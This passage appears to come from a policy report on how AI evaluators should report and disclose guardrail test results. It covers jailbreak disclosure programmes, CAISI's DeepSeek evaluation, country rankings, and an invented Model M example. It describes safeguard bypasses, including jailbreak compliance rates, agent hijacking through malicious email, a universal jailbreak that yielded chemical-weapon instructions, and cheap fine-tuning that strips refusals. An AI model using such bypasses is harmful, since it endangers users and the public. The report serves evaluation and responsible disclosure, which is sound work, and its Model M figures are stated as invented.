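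A related publication, NIST AI 800-3, separates a model's score on a fixed set of questions from its expected score on similar questions in general. The two scores can differ and require different calculations, Executive Gov reports. If a model answers three of 30 harmful requests, its rate on those 30 is 10%. The 95% interval for its rate on similar requests in general runs from about 3% to 26%. NIST illustrated its approach with results from 22 models on three benchmarks, all of which test capability.

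*Best Practice* (2026) advises evaluators to check automated grading against human judgement on a representative sample. It comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, the new name of the network of AI safety institutes that ran the multilingual tests. The guide explicitly excludes safeguard tests, red-teaming and the interpretation of results, but its advice on grading also applies to compliance rates. CAISI expects to write guidelines for other types of evaluation, and rules for reporting guardrail tests would be a useful next step.

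### Who should get the details

The more precisely a tester locates a failure, the more the finding helps both the people who want to fix it and the people who want to exploit it. Both groups can use the exact prompt, or the part of the network that produces the refusal, but can do little with a general statement such as "The model sometimes answers biology questions."

Software companies have dealt with this problem for decades. A researcher reports a flaw privately, the company gets a limited time to fix it, and the researcher then publishes. The organisation CERT/CC has coordinated such reports since 1988. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, argue that AI needs a similar system, because a company that learns of a jailbreak can usually fix it.

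In UK AISI's *From bugs to bypasses* (September 2025), AISI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) examined how far this approach could work for AI guardrails. They suggested principles for programmes that accept reports of safeguard bypasses, whether or not they offer rewards. According to Professional Security, the principles draw on the NCSC's existing toolkit for software flaws and on AISI's experience judging a Gray Swan red-teaming contest. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reports that the two bodies hoped reward programmes would help keep safeguards effective after a model's release.

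Many companies are not ready to receive such reports. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) found that 36% of 264 vendors had no disclosure channel and only 18% explicitly mentioned AI-specific risks. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak, with evidence that it produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated response.

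Some researchers doubt that the process for reporting software vulnerabilities can work for AI at all. *Position* (2024) predicts that attempts to adapt existing processes will fail, partly because nobody has settled who is responsible for a vulnerability in an AI system. This objection is especially strong for open-weight models. If a model fails after one company trained it, another fine-tuned it and a third hosted it, each might reasonably expect another to act. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on vulnerability disclosure, says of DeepSeek V4 Pro that programmes receiving reports now have to consider fine-tuned copies that nobody controls.

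A waiting period also achieves less for an open-weight model. It gives the developer time to improve the next version and hosts time to add a filter, but copies people have already downloaded remain vulnerable however long the tester waits, so withholding the details until every copy is safe would mean never publishing them.

The harm from publishing an attack depends on the type of failure. Keeping a jailbreak secret gives little protection if attackers can download a version of the same model with its refusals removed. But an exact hijacking attack could endanger users of the original model for years. Testers therefore have a much stronger reason to withhold hijacking attacks than jailbreaks, and also a stronger reason to warn users quickly that the weakness exists.

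| Choice | What outsiders get | Main benefit | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full publication | Prompts, answers and methods | Anyone can check the result | Attackers can copy it, and developers can train on the test |
| Summary publication | Model, conditions, rates and limits | Buyers and hosts can act on it | Outsiders must trust the tester |
| Restricted sharing | Nothing, or a bare notice | The developer can safely get every detail | The public cannot tell whether anyone fixed the failure |

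Full publication suits methods and harmless requests but is a poor choice for test questions that a government wants to reuse. Scale AI, which built a 600-question chemistry test with CAISI, keeps the questions from circulating so that models cannot learn them, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

CAISI uses restricted sharing for much of its work with closed developers. Its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI allow tests in classified settings and let experts from other agencies take part, according to *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026). This arrangement lets evaluators see unreleased models and discuss dangerous details, but it doesn't help a bank or a hospital choose a model.

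Restrictions can also protect a company's reputation more than the public. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that OpenAI and Anthropic reward people who find jailbreaks related to weapons of mass destruction, but require them to sign confidentiality agreements that have no end date and cover even problems the company has fixed. Anthropic runs a more open programme for cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5, in which participants sign no such agreement and may publish once they have coordinated the timing with the company. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose keeping full prompts and harmful answers confidential, but letting researchers describe their findings in general terms after a fix or a set period. They also propose an independent clearinghouse that would publish how many jailbreaks people had found in each model, how severe they were and how long each took to fix.

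For open-weight models, the best arrangement is probably a public summary and a full private record. The developer, the main hosts and at least one other government evaluator would receive the record, so that someone outside the testing body could reproduce the result. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) offers a suitable form, which covers the system, the time, a description of the flaw, the steps to reproduce it, and how often the bad output appears. The testing body should delay the summary only briefly, so that hosts can add filters, and should not hold it until there is a fix, because downloaded copies will never receive one.

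### The DeepSeek announcement and its evidence

Most people will read only the announcement of an evaluation. When the Commerce Department released CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek in September 2025, Secretary Howard Lutnick called it an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and drew conclusions about foreign AI in general. The evaluation covered three models from one Chinese company and four from two American companies.

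| Wording in the release | Evidence | A claim the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| "American AI dominates" | The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark | The best of four American models was more capable than the best of three DeepSeek models |
| DeepSeek models "cost more to use than comparable U.S. models" | One American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best, at similar performance | At least one American model was cheaper for similar work |
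| DeepSeek models are "far more susceptible to jailbreaking attacks" | 94% compliance against 8%, with a common jailbreak | DeepSeek's most secure model was much easier to jailbreak with that technique |
| Relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted" | Tests of one foreign developer's models | None about foreign AI in general |

The jailbreak finding needs the least correction, because a gap of 86 percentage points is very large. The capability claims are also broadly right for 2025, though "dominates" doesn't convey how much the gap varied between benchmarks. Ticong reports that GPT-5 scored 74% and DeepSeek V3.1 scored 40% on a cyber benchmark, while American models scored 63 to 67% and DeepSeek scored 55% on a software engineering benchmark.

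The release also gives a ratio where readers need the underlying rates. CAISI says DeepSeek models echoed four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. In one set of results reported by Ticong, DeepSeek V3.1 echoed such narratives in 5% of English answers and 12% of Chinese ones, compared with 2 to 3% for the American models. An English-speaking user would learn more from "5% against 2 to 3%" than from "four times".

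Lutnick's wording spread further than the caveats. MeriTalk described the report as revealing that the United States is outperforming China. Representative Darin LaHood hoped the report would build support for a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). The hijacking results are relevant to that bill, since an official's AI agent might read a malicious email. The jailbreak results are much less relevant, since officials probably won't ask for help with crimes. CAISI ran the weights itself, so its tests do not cover DeepSeek's own app.

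The full evaluation apparently included more caveats. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* reports that CAISI discussed why its scores differed from DeepSeek's own, with reasons including different tools, different computing budgets and random variation. A press release has no room for all of this, but it could include a sentence on which copy CAISI tested and what the results do not cover.

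Overstatement comes from more than one party and agency. Hassan, a Democrat, said after the GAO test that a terrorist can get "a concrete playbook" from a chatbot in less than 12 hours. But the investigators were professionals who added outside research, and nobody measured how a novice would do. Walsh told Cybernews that the two platforms in the bombing scenario were "free of hallucinations". But GAO's list of errors includes a wrong date for an event, and according to Homeland Security News Wire, the plans with exact dates were the bombing plans, so the error may have come from that scenario.

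### Rankings by country

President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate Chinese frontier models and assess the state of international competition, so it almost has to compare countries. There are good arguments for publishing the results. Governments set export, procurement and research policy by country, and a regular public measurement is a better basis for it than guesses or companies' marketing. Senator Budd (2026), a Republican, cited the DeepSeek evaluation in a letter and argued that more CAISI research would strengthen American competition in AI.

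Countries can be compared quite clearly on capability. CAISI compares the strongest American and Chinese models available at each date and estimates the gap at roughly eight months. A country's strongest model sets its frontier, so its weaker models do not affect the comparison.

Audit results should be reported for each model rather than averaged by country, because users get only the protection of the model they chose. Among Chinese models, GLM-5.2 resisted jailbreaks much better than the earlier DeepSeek models, and an American open-weight model from Nvidia did very badly in Gray Swan's hijacking tests. An average for either country would hide the differences that matter most to a buyer.

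In CAISI's GLM-5.2 comparison, only the closed American models had filters, so a ranking by country would also credit the United States with the filters' effect. An American company might then download an American open-weight model, believing it had the same protection.

If a minister has already announced that American AI dominates, the minister's agency may find it awkward to publish a result in which an American model does worst. Foreign developers may also dismiss the agency's findings as propaganda, including findings they could use to make their models safer.

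Grouping results by country makes more sense for censorship, because a government can press all the developers in its territory to follow the same line. But a single score per country would still be misleading, because a model's censorship can vary by language. Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with far more of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in Chinese than in English, and CAISI found it minimally censored in Spanish and Arabic.

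On balance, CAISI should publish capability gaps by country but report guardrail results by model, listing the developer's country as one fact among several. Readers can then group the models by country, by whether the weights are open, or by whether a filter was running.

### Rewriting "safe" and "unsafe"

This example and all its numbers are invented. In November 2026, a government body tests Model M, an open-weight model. It runs the 8-bit weights on its own server with the developer's system prompt and no filters. It draws 200 openly malicious cyber requests at random from a larger collection written by specialists and tries each one once in English.

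| Invented test | Result | 95% bound or interval |
|---|---|---|
| The 200 requests as written | 0 complied | Below 1.5% |
| The same requests with the best of ten public jailbreaks | 24 complied (12%) | 8% to 17% |
| 20 exploit tasks with no stated malicious purpose | 20 attempted (100%) | Above 86% |
| The 200 requests after hostile fine-tuning | 190 complied (95%) | 91% to 97% |

The testers chose the jailbreak using a separate set of requests. An automated grader flagged five of the 200 answers in the first test. Two people then read all 600 answers to the malicious requests and found that those five were refusals that used technical terms.

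The developer announces that "the model is safe", citing the first result. A claim that the data support would be longer:

> In November 2026, the unmodified 8-bit version of Model M, run without filters, complied with none of 200 openly malicious cyber requests in English. When a user asks once, the model probably complies with fewer than 1.5% of similar requests. With a public jailbreak, it complied with 12% of requests (95% interval 8% to 17%). The test did not cover other languages, other subjects, long conversations or repeated attempts.

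A critic replies that "the model is unsafe", citing the last result. That claim also needs rewriting:

> One specialist removed most of Model M's refusals in two days, using $200 of computing. The altered model complied with 95% of the same 200 requests (95% interval 91% to 97%). The unaltered model also attempted all 20 exploit development tasks that stated no malicious purpose. The testers did not measure whether its answers were correct or would help a novice more than a web search.

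The two statements are compatible, but a host and a release committee would each need a different one. An official with room for only one sentence could write, "Model M refuses openly malicious cyber requests, but jailbreaks sometimes get past the refusals, and altering the model to remove them costs about $200."
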